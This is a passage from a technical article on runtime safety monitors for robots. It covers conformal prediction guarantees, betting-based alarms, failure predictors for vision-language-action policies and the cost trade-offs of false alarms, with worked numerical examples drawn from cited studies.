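| Intent monitor (2021), 50 by 50 grid, 32 formulas, 10 steps | 0.56 for the inference and 0.55 for the simulation |
| Polynomial monitor (2024) | 0.001 to 0.002 seconds |

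The drone's position arrived every 0.4 seconds, so the lookup of reachable sets could keep up, while sampling would have fallen slightly behind.

Yoon and Sankaranarayanan do not give a unit for the 2021 times, but it is almost certainly seconds. Combining the largest map with a 32-state automaton took 0.75 units and produced 320,000 nodes. If the unit were milliseconds, their laptop would have had about six processor cycles for each node, which is too few.

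A complete forecast then took about 1.1 seconds. Yoon and Sankaranarayanan describe this as a tiny fraction of the forecast horizon, but the fraction depends on the size of the cells. In the room with walking people, ten cells in a straight line covered 1.7 to 3.8 metres. At one metre per second, the computation would take 29% to 65% of the time the forecast covers.

The inference could probably run much faster. Its running time grew almost in proportion to the number of cells on the map, although updating 32 beliefs requires only the costs of the cells next to the robot. The measured time therefore probably includes computing route costs for the whole map, which the monitor can do in advance. The monitor would then mainly have to run the simulation, and the graphics-processor program described earlier ran a similar one in 0.008 seconds.

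To see how much these delays matter, suppose a robot leaves a shared lane 30 metres before a forbidden bay. Each move covers one metre, and the monitor uses CUSUM with b = 8, which needs 5.0 moves on average. Sensing and computing take half a second each, and the robot brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared. A person takes 8 seconds to respond, a figure assumed for this example. The table gives the distance the robot covers in each stage.

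| Stage | At 1.5 m/s | At 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 0.75 m | 1.5 m |
| Gathering evidence | 5.0 m | 5.0 m |
| Computing | 0.75 m | 1.5 m |
| Human response | 12.0 m | 24.0 m |
| Braking | 2.25 m | 9.0 m |
| Total | 20.75 m | 41.0 m |

The slower robot stops about 9 metres before the bay, and the faster one drives into it. Eliminating the computing time would not keep the faster robot out of the bay, but an automatic stop would, because without the 24 metres it travels while a person responds, it needs only 17 metres to stop.

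The slower robot has distance to spare, so the monitor could gather more evidence before warning. Raising b from 8 to 12 would add 2.6 metres to the average stopping distance and increase the average distance between false alarms from 4.5 to about 247 kilometres, if the move probabilities are right.

The budget also sets a minimum horizon. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot covers 15.75 metres in the time needed for everything except gathering evidence, so the monitor has to forecast at least 16 moves ahead. With a horizon of 10 moves, V would stay at zero until the robot was 10 metres from the bay, and the robot would enter it before the person had responded.

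## Statistical guarantees on alarms

The violation probability, like the false alarm rates calculated so far, is right only if the robot moves as the monitor's formulas assume. Suppose a monitor uses β = 1.5 and assigns probability 1 to the bay as the goal of a robot in cell 6. It then calculates a probability of 0.91 that the robot will make two more moves to the right. If the robots in this corridor actually move as if β were 0.5, only 53 in 100 will make those two moves.

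A monitor is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that nine in ten of the cases it rates at 0.9 end in a violation. An operator can check this by collecting past forecasts close to 0.9 and counting the violations that followed. If there were 53 in 100, the operator can relabel 0.9 as 0.53. However, relabeling requires many recorded violations, and it doesn't help the monitor distinguish dangerous robots from harmless ones. For example, a monitor that gives every mission the average risk of 1 in 1,000 is calibrated, but an operator can't use it to decide which robots to stop.

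Conformal prediction needs fewer past runs and gives a proven guarantee of how often forecast errors stay within a margin. It doesn't give the probability that a particular robot will enter the bay.

### Conformal prediction with 99 past runs

The method has four steps:

1. Hold out some past runs that played no part in building or tuning the forecaster.
2. Make a forecast for each of these runs and measure its error, such as the distance between the forecast and actual positions five seconds later.
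3. Sort the errors and pick one of the larger ones as the margin.
4. Widen every new forecast by that margin.

With K held-out runs and an allowed error rate δ, the margin is the p-th smallest error, where

p = (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

For 99 runs and a 10% error rate, p = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the margin is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 1.8 metres, the monitor draws a circle of that radius around each new forecast position and raises an alarm if the circle touches the bay.

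This works because, if the new run resembles the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list of all their errors. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This argument doesn't depend on how the forecaster works, so it holds even for a poor forecaster, though the margin will be wide.

A lower error rate requires more runs, with a minimum of 9 for a 10% error rate, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. With fewer runs, the formula gives a position past the end of the list of errors, so the margin is infinite.

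"Resembles" here means "is exchangeable with", which requires that the 100 runs be equally probable in any order. Independent runs of the same robot under the same conditions satisfy this, but a software update or a new floor layout can break it. Ten readings from one run don't count as ten runs, because their errors tend to be similar.

The 90% is also an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the operator might have collected. Some sets contain mostly easy runs and give too small a margin. For any one set, the share of new runs that stay within the margin usually lies between 84% and 96%. With 999 runs, the range narrows to 88% to 92%.

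### From position errors to specifications

A monitor has to judge a robot's whole path against a specification. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023) do this in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* with a robustness score, which measures how far a path is from breaking the specification. For "stay out of the bay for the next 200 steps", the score can be the robot's smallest distance from the bay during that time, or a negative number if the robot enters it. When a specification joins two requirements with "and", its score is the lower of their two scores.

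Their direct method applies conformal prediction to this score. For each held-out run, it subtracts the actual score from the forecast score to measure how much the forecast overestimated it. Suppose the resulting margin is 1.8 metres. If the forecast path stays 3 metres from the bay, the monitor reports a clearance of at least 1.2 metres and certifies the run as safe. If the forecast clearance is 1.5 metres, the monitor can't certify the run and raises an alarm.

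Their indirect method instead puts a margin around the forecast position at every future step, then finds the worst score of any path within those margins. All the margins have to hold at once, so the method divides the allowed error rate by the number of steps. For a 5% error rate over 200 steps, that leaves 0.025% per step, which requires at least 3,999 held-out runs, compared with 19 for the direct method. But the indirect method also shows which part of the specification is at risk.

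Lindemann and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated F-16 fighter that had to stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds. They used 5,680 held-out runs and allowed a 5% error rate. With the direct method, the error stayed within the margin in 96 of 100 test runs. No run that either method certified broke the specification, although the indirect method gave more pessimistic scores. They tested only the direct method on two controllers of a simulated car in a long left turn, with just 200 held-out runs for each. For the requirement to stay close to the lane's centre, the error was within the margin in 95 of 100 runs with each controller.

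This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. The monitor misses a violation only if the error exceeds the margin, so at most 5% of all runs contain a missed violation. But if only 1 run in 1,000 ends in a violation, a monitor that never raises an alarm also meets that limit. The 5% is also a share of all runs, so if the monitor certifies only a fifth of them, up to a quarter of the certified runs could still end in a violation.

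The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms. To limit them, the operator can calibrate a second margin from errors in the other direction and raise an alarm only if the forecast score is still negative after adding that margin. If the score falls between the two margins, the monitor can report only that the outcome is uncertain.

### A separate margin for each goal

A guarantee that holds on average over runs can be met even when forecasts for one goal are poor. Suppose 95% of robots go to the dock, 5% go to the bay, and the forecaster always predicts a trip to the dock. If the guarantee allows a 10% error rate, a small margin around that forecast can satisfy it while being wrong for every robot that enters the bay. If the forecaster allows for both goals, a single interval has to cover everything from a safe trip to a violation, which is accurate but gives no useful warning.

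Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios*, calculate a separate interval of robustness scores for each mode, or kind of future. They train a diffusion model, a neural network that generates samples by gradually removing noise, to produce possible paths from the current state. A classifier sorts these paths by mode, such as turning left, turning right or going straight. For each mode, the method takes the range of the middle 90% of the paths' robustness scores, then adjusts it using past runs of the same mode.

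The table compares the average total width of the modes' individual intervals with the average width of a single interval for all modes. Each mode's interval was meant to contain 90% of that mode's actual scores.

| Test | Single interval | Separate intervals | Lowest share covered in any mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal with three stable levels | 23.20 | 10.80 | 89.9% |
| Crossroad, right turn forbidden | 15.37 | 7.42 | 95.3% |
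| Crossroad, avoiding another car | 10.02 | 11.86 | 86.6% |
| Crossroad with car, pedestrian and turn rule | 15.03 | 8.46 | 92.6% |
| Room with obstacles | 1.09 | infinite | 86.2% |

Separating the modes made the intervals about half as wide when some modes were safe and others were not, but slightly wider when the only rule was to avoid the other car and every mode was safe. In the room, two of the four routes were rare, so the method could not produce a finite interval for every mode. A forbidden bay is likely to cause the same problem, because few past robots have gone there.

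Cairoli and colleagues write that their method always reached the target in every mode, but some of the shares they report are below it, at 86% to 88%. Shortfalls of this size may come from the limited number of calibration runs.

For a robot that could be heading to the bay or the dock, this method can show that only the trip to the bay would break the specification. The probability of each trip still comes from goal inference and has no guarantee. The violation probability combines these probabilities with the method's results, so it has no guarantee either.

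### Calibrating on runs that ended in a violation

The designer has to calibrate the monitor on violations to limit the share of them that it misses. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) does this for test pilots, who fly demanding manoeuvres in aircraft whose exact behaviour is still unknown. The pilot should abort a manoeuvre before the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, and the monitor has to give at least 0.25 seconds' warning.

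The researchers simulated a manoeuvre in which the pilot pushes the rudder one way for a second and then the other way for a second. They varied the aircraft's parameters at random until they had 50 unsafe runs. During a flight, the monitor works as follows:

1. It takes the last three measurements, which are 0.05 seconds apart.
2. A linear model predicts the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead.
3. The monitor compares this prediction with predictions from past runs and scores whether it is closer to an unsafe example or a safe one.
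4. It raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold calibrated on the unsafe runs.

For a 10% miss rate, the threshold is the 46th of the 50 unsafe scores, counting from the most clearly unsafe. The smallest miss rate that 50 unsafe runs can support is about 2%.

Feldman and colleagues repeated the procedure with 10 datasets and tested it on 500 runs. The share of unsafe runs without a timely alarm stayed below the chosen limit. The monitor also raised no alarm in most safe runs over a wide range of limits, although the researchers plot these rates without giving numbers. The monitor performed worse without the prediction step. The only version that performed better than the full monitor applied the 0.5 g limit directly to the predicted acceleration, which is possible only when the safety rule is a simple formula.

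These results come from a linear flight simulation, and a quarter of a second leaves a pilot hardly any time to react. The same calibration method would work in the warehouse. An operator could take past missions that ended in a violation, record for each one the highest violation probability the monitor gave while there was still time to stop the robot, and set the threshold low enough that 90% of those missions would have triggered an alarm in time.

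### Bounds that hold for a whole mission

The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of checks in a mission, so a low limit for each check doesn't guarantee a low chance over the whole mission. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, 200 independent checks have an 87% chance of producing at least one. More checks don't raise the chance of missing a violation in this way, because one timely alarm is enough to warn of it.

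One solution is to score each past mission by its highest violation probability. The operator scores 99 harmless missions and uses the 90th smallest score as the alarm threshold. If the monitor sounds only above that threshold and makes its checks in the same way as before, at most 10% of new harmless missions will set it off. For a limit of 0.1%, 999 harmless missions are enough. Limiting missed violations requires many more missions. A 2% limit needs at least 49 past violations, which would take about 49,000 missions if 1 in 1,000 ends in a violation. The operator would probably have to simulate the violations.

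A guarantee that covers every moment of an episode can require a much wider margin than one that covers a single random moment. Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) measured the difference for a robot crossing a road among pedestrians in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*. Their monitors use camera images to judge whether the robot has been safe over the last few steps and make no forecast. For one requirement, a 90% guarantee at a single random moment needed a margin of 0.39, and the monitor certified 96.7% of time steps as safe. A 90% guarantee for the entire episode needed a margin of 5.82, and the monitor certified only 49.8% of time steps, even though the robot met the requirement at every step.

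Another approach needs no calibration runs and treats monitoring as a betting game. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the claim that the robot is behaving as expected. It chooses each stake before the robot moves, and the bets are fair, so if the claim is true, the monitor's average wealth can't grow. Its chance of ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20, because otherwise it could stop there and have an average above 1. This result is called Ville's inequality. A monitor that raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often it checks.

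Suppose the claim is that the corridor robot is going to the dock with β = 1. A fair bet multiplies the monitor's wealth by 7.4 after a move to the right and by 0.14 after a move to the left. Two moves to the right raise the wealth to 55 and set off the alarm. In an endless corridor, a robot that is always heading for the dock has a 1.8% chance of ever setting it off. CUSUM with b = 4 also raises an alarm after two moves to the right, but it gives a false alarm every 79 moves on average because it discards earlier moves toward the dock. The betting monitor keeps counting those moves, which can delay its alarm. If the robot makes three moves toward the dock before its goal changes, the wealth drops to 0.0025, and the alarm then takes five moves to the right instead of two.

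*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this delay by adjusting the stake. Its monitor tests a barrier certificate, a function that assigns a number to each state of the robot. The number must be at least 1 everywhere outside the safe region, and on average it must not increase as the robot moves. If both conditions hold and the robot starts in a state where the number is 0.02, its chance of ever leaving the safe region is at most 2%. The monitor bets that the number will rise but stops betting when the recent trend is downward, so it doesn't lose wealth while the robot is behaving well.

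The monitor was tested over 400 steps with a 5% limit on the alarm rate. When the certificate was valid, the rate was at most 0.9% from every starting state tested. With two invalid certificates, it exceeded 5% from about 80% of the starting states.

But an alarm from this monitor means the certificate has failed, not that the robot is about to enter a forbidden region. In one system with an invalid certificate, the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs, although the system never left the safe region. All of these were false alarms by the definition used for supervisors, and the 5% limit doesn't cover them.

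The monitor can also fail to warn in time. In 180 runs of a simulated robot arm with faults such as rotated commands, the arm left its workspace 83 times. Stopping it at the alarm reduced this to 19. Some of the remaining exits happened within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up. This test used a lower alarm threshold early in the run, which raises the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. With the standard threshold, the arm still left its workspace 40 times when stopped at the alarm.

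The guarantee applies to each mission separately, so at a 5% limit, 1,000 missions could produce 50 false alarms on average. Cao and colleagues suggest dividing the limit among the missions. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 1,000 missions below 5%, the monitor would have to wait until its wealth reached 20,000 before raising an alarm, which delays real warnings.

Betting can also test whether a robot is making progress toward a required region. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that, at each step, either moves 0.01 toward its target or slips back 0.01. The certificate assumes that the robot slips a quarter of the time. Each slip scores 0.75 and each forward step −0.25, so the average score is zero if the assumption is right. If the robot reaches an unexpected slope and slips more often, the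 monitor's wealth grows. When the specification is "reach the dock" with no deadline, no finite path can prove failure, but the growing wealth gives a supervisor evidence of trouble.

These tests need an exact claim to bet against, but a monitor might have only a rough one. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) requires the limit on false alarms to hold for every process that a model allows. It could suit a model that allows any β between 0.5 and 2, so that a robot that is merely less efficient than usual doesn't count as a deviation.

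### When past runs no longer represent new ones

Conformal guarantees fail when conditions change, unless the margin allows for the change. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to changes whose size has a known limit. One way to measure the change is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the old and new probabilities of any event. If 1 run in 20 is now of a kind that hardly ever occurred before, the distance is about 0.05.

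With this measure, the rank of the error that sets the margin becomes

p = (K + 1)(1 − δ + ε), rounded up

where ε is the limit on the distance. With 99 past runs and a 10% error rate, a limit of 0.05 moves the margin from the 90th to the 95th smallest error. At 0.09 it is the largest error on record, and at 0.10 no finite margin is enough. Collecting more of the old runs doesn't help at that point, because the new kind of run could account for the entire 10% by itself.

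The operator also has to know ε and can't learn it from past runs. A simulator's developers may be able to estimate how much the simulator differs from the real robot. But if a robot receives a goal that no earlier robot had, or a new policy for choosing its moves, the old runs don't show how large the resulting errors could be.

A threshold set for one false alarm rate can give a much higher rate on new data. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of several robot-arm monitors for a 5% false alarm rate on one set of simulated runs, then measured the rate on others. For a monitor that reads the internal signals of the robot's policy, the rate rose to 26.5% on new tasks. For a simpler monitor that counts the steps since the arm last made progress, it was about 7% on new runs of the same tasks. The thresholds were not conformal and the monitors were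 different, so the new tasks may explain only part of the gap.

When the robot's policy or tasks change, the operator needs new calibration runs. A 1% error rate requires at least 99 runs. At one mission every ten minutes, these take 16.5 hours, during which the old guarantee doesn't apply.

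## Robots run by learned policies

A policy is the program that chooses a robot's actions. One kind of policy, a vision-language-action model, is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the mug in the sink", and outputs the robot's movements. Many of these models output a chunk of actions at once, and the robot carries out the whole chunk before the model processes a new image.

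The earlier method is hard to apply to such a robot because it needs a map with labelled cells and a cost for every move. In a kitchen, the mug and the sink may be represented only as pixels, and nobody has assigned a cost to each arm movement. An engineer could add a detector for each concept in the specification, but Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) that such detectors are brittle and that every new concept may need another one.

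The operator also states the goal in words, so the main uncertainty is often whether the robot will complete the task. A robot that closes its gripper beside the mug and carries on has the right goal but is failing, even though its movements may look efficient throughout. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, add that estimates of position and contact are not enough to determine how far a task has progressed, because progress also depends on what happened earlier and what counts as finished.

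Most monitors for these robots therefore predict failure. The table shows the main designs of 2025 and 2026.

| Monitor | What goes in | What comes out | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure readout | the policy's internal activations | a failure score | failure, in one case also its type |
| Progress probe | the policy's internal activations | the share of the task still to do | failure, if progress falls behind |
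| World model | camera images and planned actions | a failure score | failure |
| Temporal logic over images | camera images and reference images | a verdict on the run so far | nothing; it reports a place or condition already reached |

### Readouts from inside the policy

Activations are the numbers a network computes between its input and output. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small detector on activations from successful and failed runs to output a single score for the likelihood of failure. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a detector that also predicts the type of failure, which helps in choosing a response. Training on the part of each run just before the failure raised early detection by up to 30% over the best earlier learned monitor, at the same false alarm rate.

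A readout can rank moments by danger very well and still give far too many warnings. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which cut a policy's success rate from 57% to 17%. In failed runs, their readout scored a moment shortly before failure higher than an earlier one 97% of the time. But with a warning threshold set at the 95th percentile of scores on unaltered images, it gave an average of 3.3 separate warnings per run on those same images. Some of these may have been justified, since the policy often failed even with a clear view. The 97% is also inflated, because the test runs used the same tasks and starting positions as the training runs.

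Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, use only successful runs for training. They label each moment of a run with the share of time remaining, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end, and fit a linear formula that estimates this share from the activations. During operation, the score is

s(t) = ẑ(t) − (1 − t/μ)

Here ẑ(t) is the estimated share of the task remaining at step t, and μ is the average length of a successful run. If μ is 200 steps, a robot at step 150 should have 0.25 of the task left. If the probe's estimate is 0.70, the score is 0.45, and the monitor raises an alarm if the score exceeds its threshold.

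The probe was trained on successful runs of six simulated tasks and tested on 600 runs, half of which failed. The table shows the cumulative share of failures detected at each point in the run, with thresholds set for a 5% false alarm rate. The second row shows a version of *SAFE* that has a memory of earlier steps and needed both successful and failed runs for training.

| | First quarter | Halfway | Three quarters | End |
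|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| *SAFE* with memory | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |

On average, the probe's detection came 60% of the way through the run. The failure may already have happened by then, so this figure does not show how much warning the probe gives. In the example that Bhardwaj and colleagues plot, the alarm sounds close to the failure. The probe's main advantages are that it needs no recorded failures and adds only 0.026 milliseconds to the policy's computation.

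Part of the monitor's success could come from elapsed time, because the score rises with t even if the probe's estimate stays the same. At step 400 in the example, the expected share is −1, so the score is 1 even if the probe estimates that the task is finished. A monitor of this kind will do well on any test in which failed runs last longer than successful ones. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found an extreme case in which every failed run hit the time limit, and a simple count of steps separated failures from successes perfectly.

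On a real robot arm, the probe's ability to tell failed moments from successful ones varied widely between tasks. It scored 0.92 on moving an open bag of candy but 0.26 on pouring coffee beans, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Its pouring score rose to 0.84 when the researchers left that task out of the training data. Each task had only 20 test runs, so these individual scores are probably unreliable.

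### Comparing the camera image with a prediction

A world model is a network that predicts how a scene will change if the robot takes given actions. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CheckVLA*, use one to check a chunk of actions while the robot carries it out:

1. The world model takes the latest image and the remaining actions, and predicts a numerical summary of the next few images.
2. The monitor compares each prediction with the image that arrives.
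3. A second network combines the recent differences into a risk score, so that one noisy image does not set off the alarm.
4. If the score crosses a conformal threshold, the policy computes new actions to replace the rest of the chunk.

Suppose a mug slips out of the gripper partway through a chunk of actions. The remaining actions still look sensible, but the world model predicts a mug moving with the hand, while the camera shows an empty hand.

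Liu and colleagues tested the monitor in simulated kitchens by physically disturbing the robot during 12 multi-stage tasks. They counted a detection as timely if the robot could start new actions while one of the repairs they tested could still succeed. This measure is more useful than seconds of lead time because the time available varies between disturbances. The monitor detected 77.9% of the failures in time and raised a false alarm in 4.8% of otherwise successful runs. When they retrained the world model without the planned actions, timely detection fell to 48.6%. Much of the benefit therefore comes from knowing what the robot is trying to do next.

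Even when alarms came in time, they prevented few failures. Replacing the actions turned 16.9% of the runs from failure to success and 2.8% from success to failure. The other runs either had the same outcome regardless, or this policy could not repair them.

*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model to predict the result of the next chunk of actions before the robot carries it out. A second network uses the predictions so far to estimate whether the whole run will fail. Training needs only the final outcome of each run. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm, was 0.94 on short tabletop tasks and 0.78 on household tasks that took about 8,600 steps. The best results on the household tasks came with a false alarm limit of 20%. If the actual false alarm rate was also 20%, the monitor detected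 about 76% of failures.

A monitor trained on one policy may not work on another. On a real arm, a version of *Foresight* trained on runs of the policy π0.5 scored 0.82 on a simpler policy, but a version trained on the simpler policy scored 0.52 on π0.5, about the same as guessing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that π0.5 sometimes recovers after missing an object, and that a monitor trained without examples of recovery may classify it as failure. *ReAP* (2026) describes a related design that learns to recognise failures in images, then applies the same test to predicted images before the robot acts.

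### Writing a specification with reference images

None of these monitors uses a specification, so an operator cannot give them a rule such as keeping the arm away from the stove. Kapoor and colleagues make such rules possible by defining places and conditions with photographs.

An image encoder turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers, and similar scenes usually get similar lists. The operator supplies one or more reference images of the hand near the stove. The statement "near the stove" is true whenever the distance between the current embedding and the closest reference embedding is at most a threshold ε. The rule is then □¬stove, the same as on a labelled map.

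In one example, the rule is that the gripper must not be holding an object, and the reference images show an object it has not grasped. The monitor reports a violation when the distance from these images exceeds a threshold of 0.409. Over four steps the distance is 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, so the monitor reports a violation at the fourth step, when the gripper takes hold of the object.

The method was tested on a simulated car whose true position was known. For rules about reaching and avoiding places, the monitor agreed with the true verdict more than 96% of the time. With a threshold chosen for overall accuracy, it detected 83% of the moments when the car was at its goal, and 87% of these detections were correct. A conformal threshold raised the detection rate to 93% but lowered the share of correct detections to 79%. On recordings of real robot arms, the method worked much better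 than asking a vision-language model whether each stage was complete, but it got the order of stages wrong in one of five recordings because two stages looked too similar.

This monitor judges only the run so far, so it reports that the hand is near the stove only once the hand is already there. The camera-based monitors of Hoxha and colleagues have the same limit, but operators can change the rules without retraining. A single trained network estimates a fixed set of quantities, such as the smallest clearance over the last few steps, and the monitor can combine these into new rules.

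A designer could make Kapoor and colleagues' method predictive by applying its distance test to embeddings predicted by a world model. If the predicted embeddings for the next chunk come within ε of the stove images, the monitor could warn before the arm moves. The encoder in the car experiment already came from a world model, so the necessary components exist. But errors in the predicted embeddings would add to errors in the distance test, and the designer would have to recalibrate the threshold for each step of the forecast.

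### The latest moment at which an intervention can succeed

An alarm is useful only if a response to it can still change the outcome. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured this in their October 2026 study, RESCUE. They ran two policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, through 1,562 simulated runs of tabletop tasks, of which 262 failed. Every 8 or 10 steps, they saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy. They then restarted the simulation 128,340 times from these saved states, using one of two interventions:

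- **Continue.** The policy carries on, with small random disturbances to the arm's movements.
- **Scripted recovery.** The arm freezes, lowers and opens its gripper if the gripper command was positive, pulls back, and returns control to the policy. This takes 20 or 30 steps.

The recoverability horizon is the last saved state from which some available intervention has at least a 50% chance of completing the task in the remaining time. It differs from the forecast horizon H, which the designer chooses. The researchers estimated the chance of success cautiously, requiring three successes out of four restarts from a state. They made up to 16 restarts where the result was close.

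The table gives the results for OpenVLA-OFT on tasks with added difficulties such as sensor noise. Each run had a limit of 220 steps, and 66 runs failed.

| Available intervention | Failures with a recoverable state | Median horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 14 of 66 | step 44 |
| Scripted recovery | 33 of 66 | step 64 |
| Either one | 34 of 66 | step 64 |

Continuing could have saved those 14 failed runs because the outcome was still open at the saved state, and slightly different movements would usually have led to success. In 32 runs, neither intervention had a good enough chance of success from any saved state, so even a perfect alarm could not have made a rescue likely with either one.

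The script did not help with every policy. With π0.5, intervening could save 25 of 55 failures with or without the script, but the median horizon was earlier with it (step 70) than without it (step 90). With deliberately weakened versions of OpenVLA-OFT, the script reduced the number of recoverable failures. One reason may be that the script uses up part of the remaining time.

In more than half of the failures where the alarm time could be compared with the horizon, each monitor in the study sounded after the horizon, when it was too late for continuing to work. But for OpenVLA-OFT, an alarm at a random moment would also have been late about 73% of the time, so the lateness partly reflects how early the horizon falls.

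### A break-even false alarm rate

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop the robot, reset the scene and start again. Stopping a run that would have failed saves the time it would have wasted. Stopping a run that would have succeeded costs an unnecessary reset and another attempt. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues derive the false alarm rate at which the two balance:

f* = (p / (1 − p)) × d × c × (T_f − t_d) / (Δ + C)

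Δ = 1 + c × (t_fa − T_s)

All costs are in units of one reset. The symbols are:

- f*: the break-even false alarm rate, as a share of the runs that would have succeeded;
- p: the share of runs that fail without a monitor;
- d: the share of failing runs in which the alarm sounds;
- c: the cost of one step of running time;
- T_f: the average length of those failing runs if nobody stops them;
- t_d: the average step at which the alarm sounds in them;
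- t_fa: the average step of a false alarm;
- T_s: the average length that the falsely stopped runs would have had;
- Δ: the cost of the unnecessary reset, minus the running time saved by stopping early;
- C: the average cost of completing a task from a fresh start without a monitor, including failed attempts.

One example is OpenVLA-OFT on the harder tasks, with a monitor that counts the steps since the arm last made progress. The researchers treat the 97 steps of a typical successful run as equivalent to a tenth of a reset, so c = 0.1/97 ≈ 0.00103. The other values are p = 0.1372, d = 0.879, T_f = 220, t_d = 133, t_fa = 61.9, T_s = 116 and C = 0.297.

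In 1,000 runs, about 137 fail. The monitor stops 87.9% of these an average of 87 steps early, which saves 137.2 × 0.879 × 87 × 0.00103 ≈ 10.8 resets. The reset after a failure does not count, because a failed run needs one anyway. Each false alarm adds Δ + C = 0.944 + 0.297 ≈ 1.24 resets. The savings therefore offset 10.8/1.24 ≈ 8.7 false alarms among the 863 runs that would have succeeded, which gives f* ≈ 1.0%.

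The monitor's actual false alarm rate was 7.25%, or about 63 false alarms. Using it required 0.08 more resets per completed task than never intervening.

An ideal detector would recognise every failing run at its first step (d = 1 and t_d = 0). Even then, the break-even rate would be only 2.8% to 3.3% for OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0% to 2.4% for π0.5, depending on when the false alarms come and which runs they interrupt. The rate is low because most runs succeed and a failing run wastes at most 220 steps, worth less than a quarter of a reset.

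No monitor in the study lowered the cost on these two main conditions, although the monitors would have passed standard measures of detection and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons. With weakened policies that failed more often, one monitor lowered the cost in three of six tests. Using the scripted recovery instead of a reset cut the extra cost of alarms by a factor of 3 to 13, but did not clearly make any monitor worthwhile on the main conditions.

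### When a failure does harm

Every failure in this study was a task that ran out of time, with no damage or injury, so stopping early only saved time. If a failure means that the arm enters a forbidden region and does damage equivalent to D resets, an alarm in time to prevent the entry also avoids that damage, and the term c × (T_f − t_d) becomes c × (T_f − t_d) + D. The average cost C also rises by D × p/(1 − p), because new attempts can do the same damage.

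In the worked example, damage equivalent to one reset raises the break-even rate from 1.0% to 10.9%. The effect is larger for rare, serious violations. If only 1 run in 1,000 fails and the other inputs stay the same, the break-even rate is about 0.008% without damage and 7.7% with damage equivalent to 100 resets. At 7.7%, only about 1 alarm in 90 would be real, but the monitor would still break even.

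In this calculation, d includes only alarms that come early enough to stop the arm. A monitor that recognises failures halfway through a run may save some time on a fumbled grasp but warn too late to keep a hand away from a hot stove.

### Whether an inferred goal still helps

Inferring a robot's goal is useful mainly because the robot may not follow its instruction. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, show that current policies often do not. They gave four policies a familiar simulated scene but changed the instruction to name a different object, which was also visible and within reach. The robot went for the object from the original instruction in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, and for the newly named one in 0.5% to 13%. Two of the policies behaved much the same way on a real robot. The likely reason is that in many training datasets each scene always comes with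 the same task, so a policy can do well by recognising the scene.

Jiang and colleagues could read the newly named object from the policies' activations with high accuracy, even while the arm moved toward the old one. A monitor that reads the goal from activations can therefore get the assigned goal instead of the one the robot is pursuing. *Act with Intent* (2026) describes a policy trained to represent its intent explicitly, so that decoders can recover an object and an action from the representation. A monitor could use this representation only if the arm reliably follows it, including when the instruction and the scene conflict.

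Movement is better evidence in this case. A monitor could treat each visible object as a possible goal and apply noisy rationality as before, with shorter hand paths to the goal treated as more likely. It would still need a detector to locate the objects, but not a map of the whole kitchen.

The failure monitors might miss this kind of error because a competent grasp of the wrong object looks much like success. The hand closes on something, and the camera images match the world model's predictions. A progress probe trained on runs in which the scene and the instruction agreed might also estimate normal progress. This is a conjecture, because the monitors' reported detection rates do not separate such grasps from slips and stalls.

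The policy's own planned actions are also a strong alternative to goal inference. In *CheckVLA*, a chunk of 50 planned actions covers five seconds, and a monitor with access to the chunk can calculate where the hand will go in that time. An inferred goal can add warnings only if they concern what happens after the chunk ends or if the monitor has no access to the policy.

An experiment to settle the question would keep the scene fixed, vary the instruction, and make one object, such as a knife, forbidden. The runs should include correct grasps, fumbled grasps, and competent grasps of the wrong object, which would sometimes be the knife. The researchers would compare a failure monitor alone, the same monitor with access to the planned actions, and a version that also infers the goal from the hand's movement, all at the same false alarm rate per run. They would measure the share of reaches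 for the knife that each monitor reports while the arm can still stop, and would restart runs from saved states to determine whether it could. On present evidence, goal inference should help detect wrong targets when action chunks are short or hidden from the monitor, but should help very little with slips.

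## What human supervisors can do with the warnings

A supervisor who receives an alarm has to decide whether to believe it and what to do, often while watching other robots. Some practical experience of this comes from drone traffic, where service providers already compare flights with their declared intents and the US regulator has measured how quickly the providers' warnings arrive.

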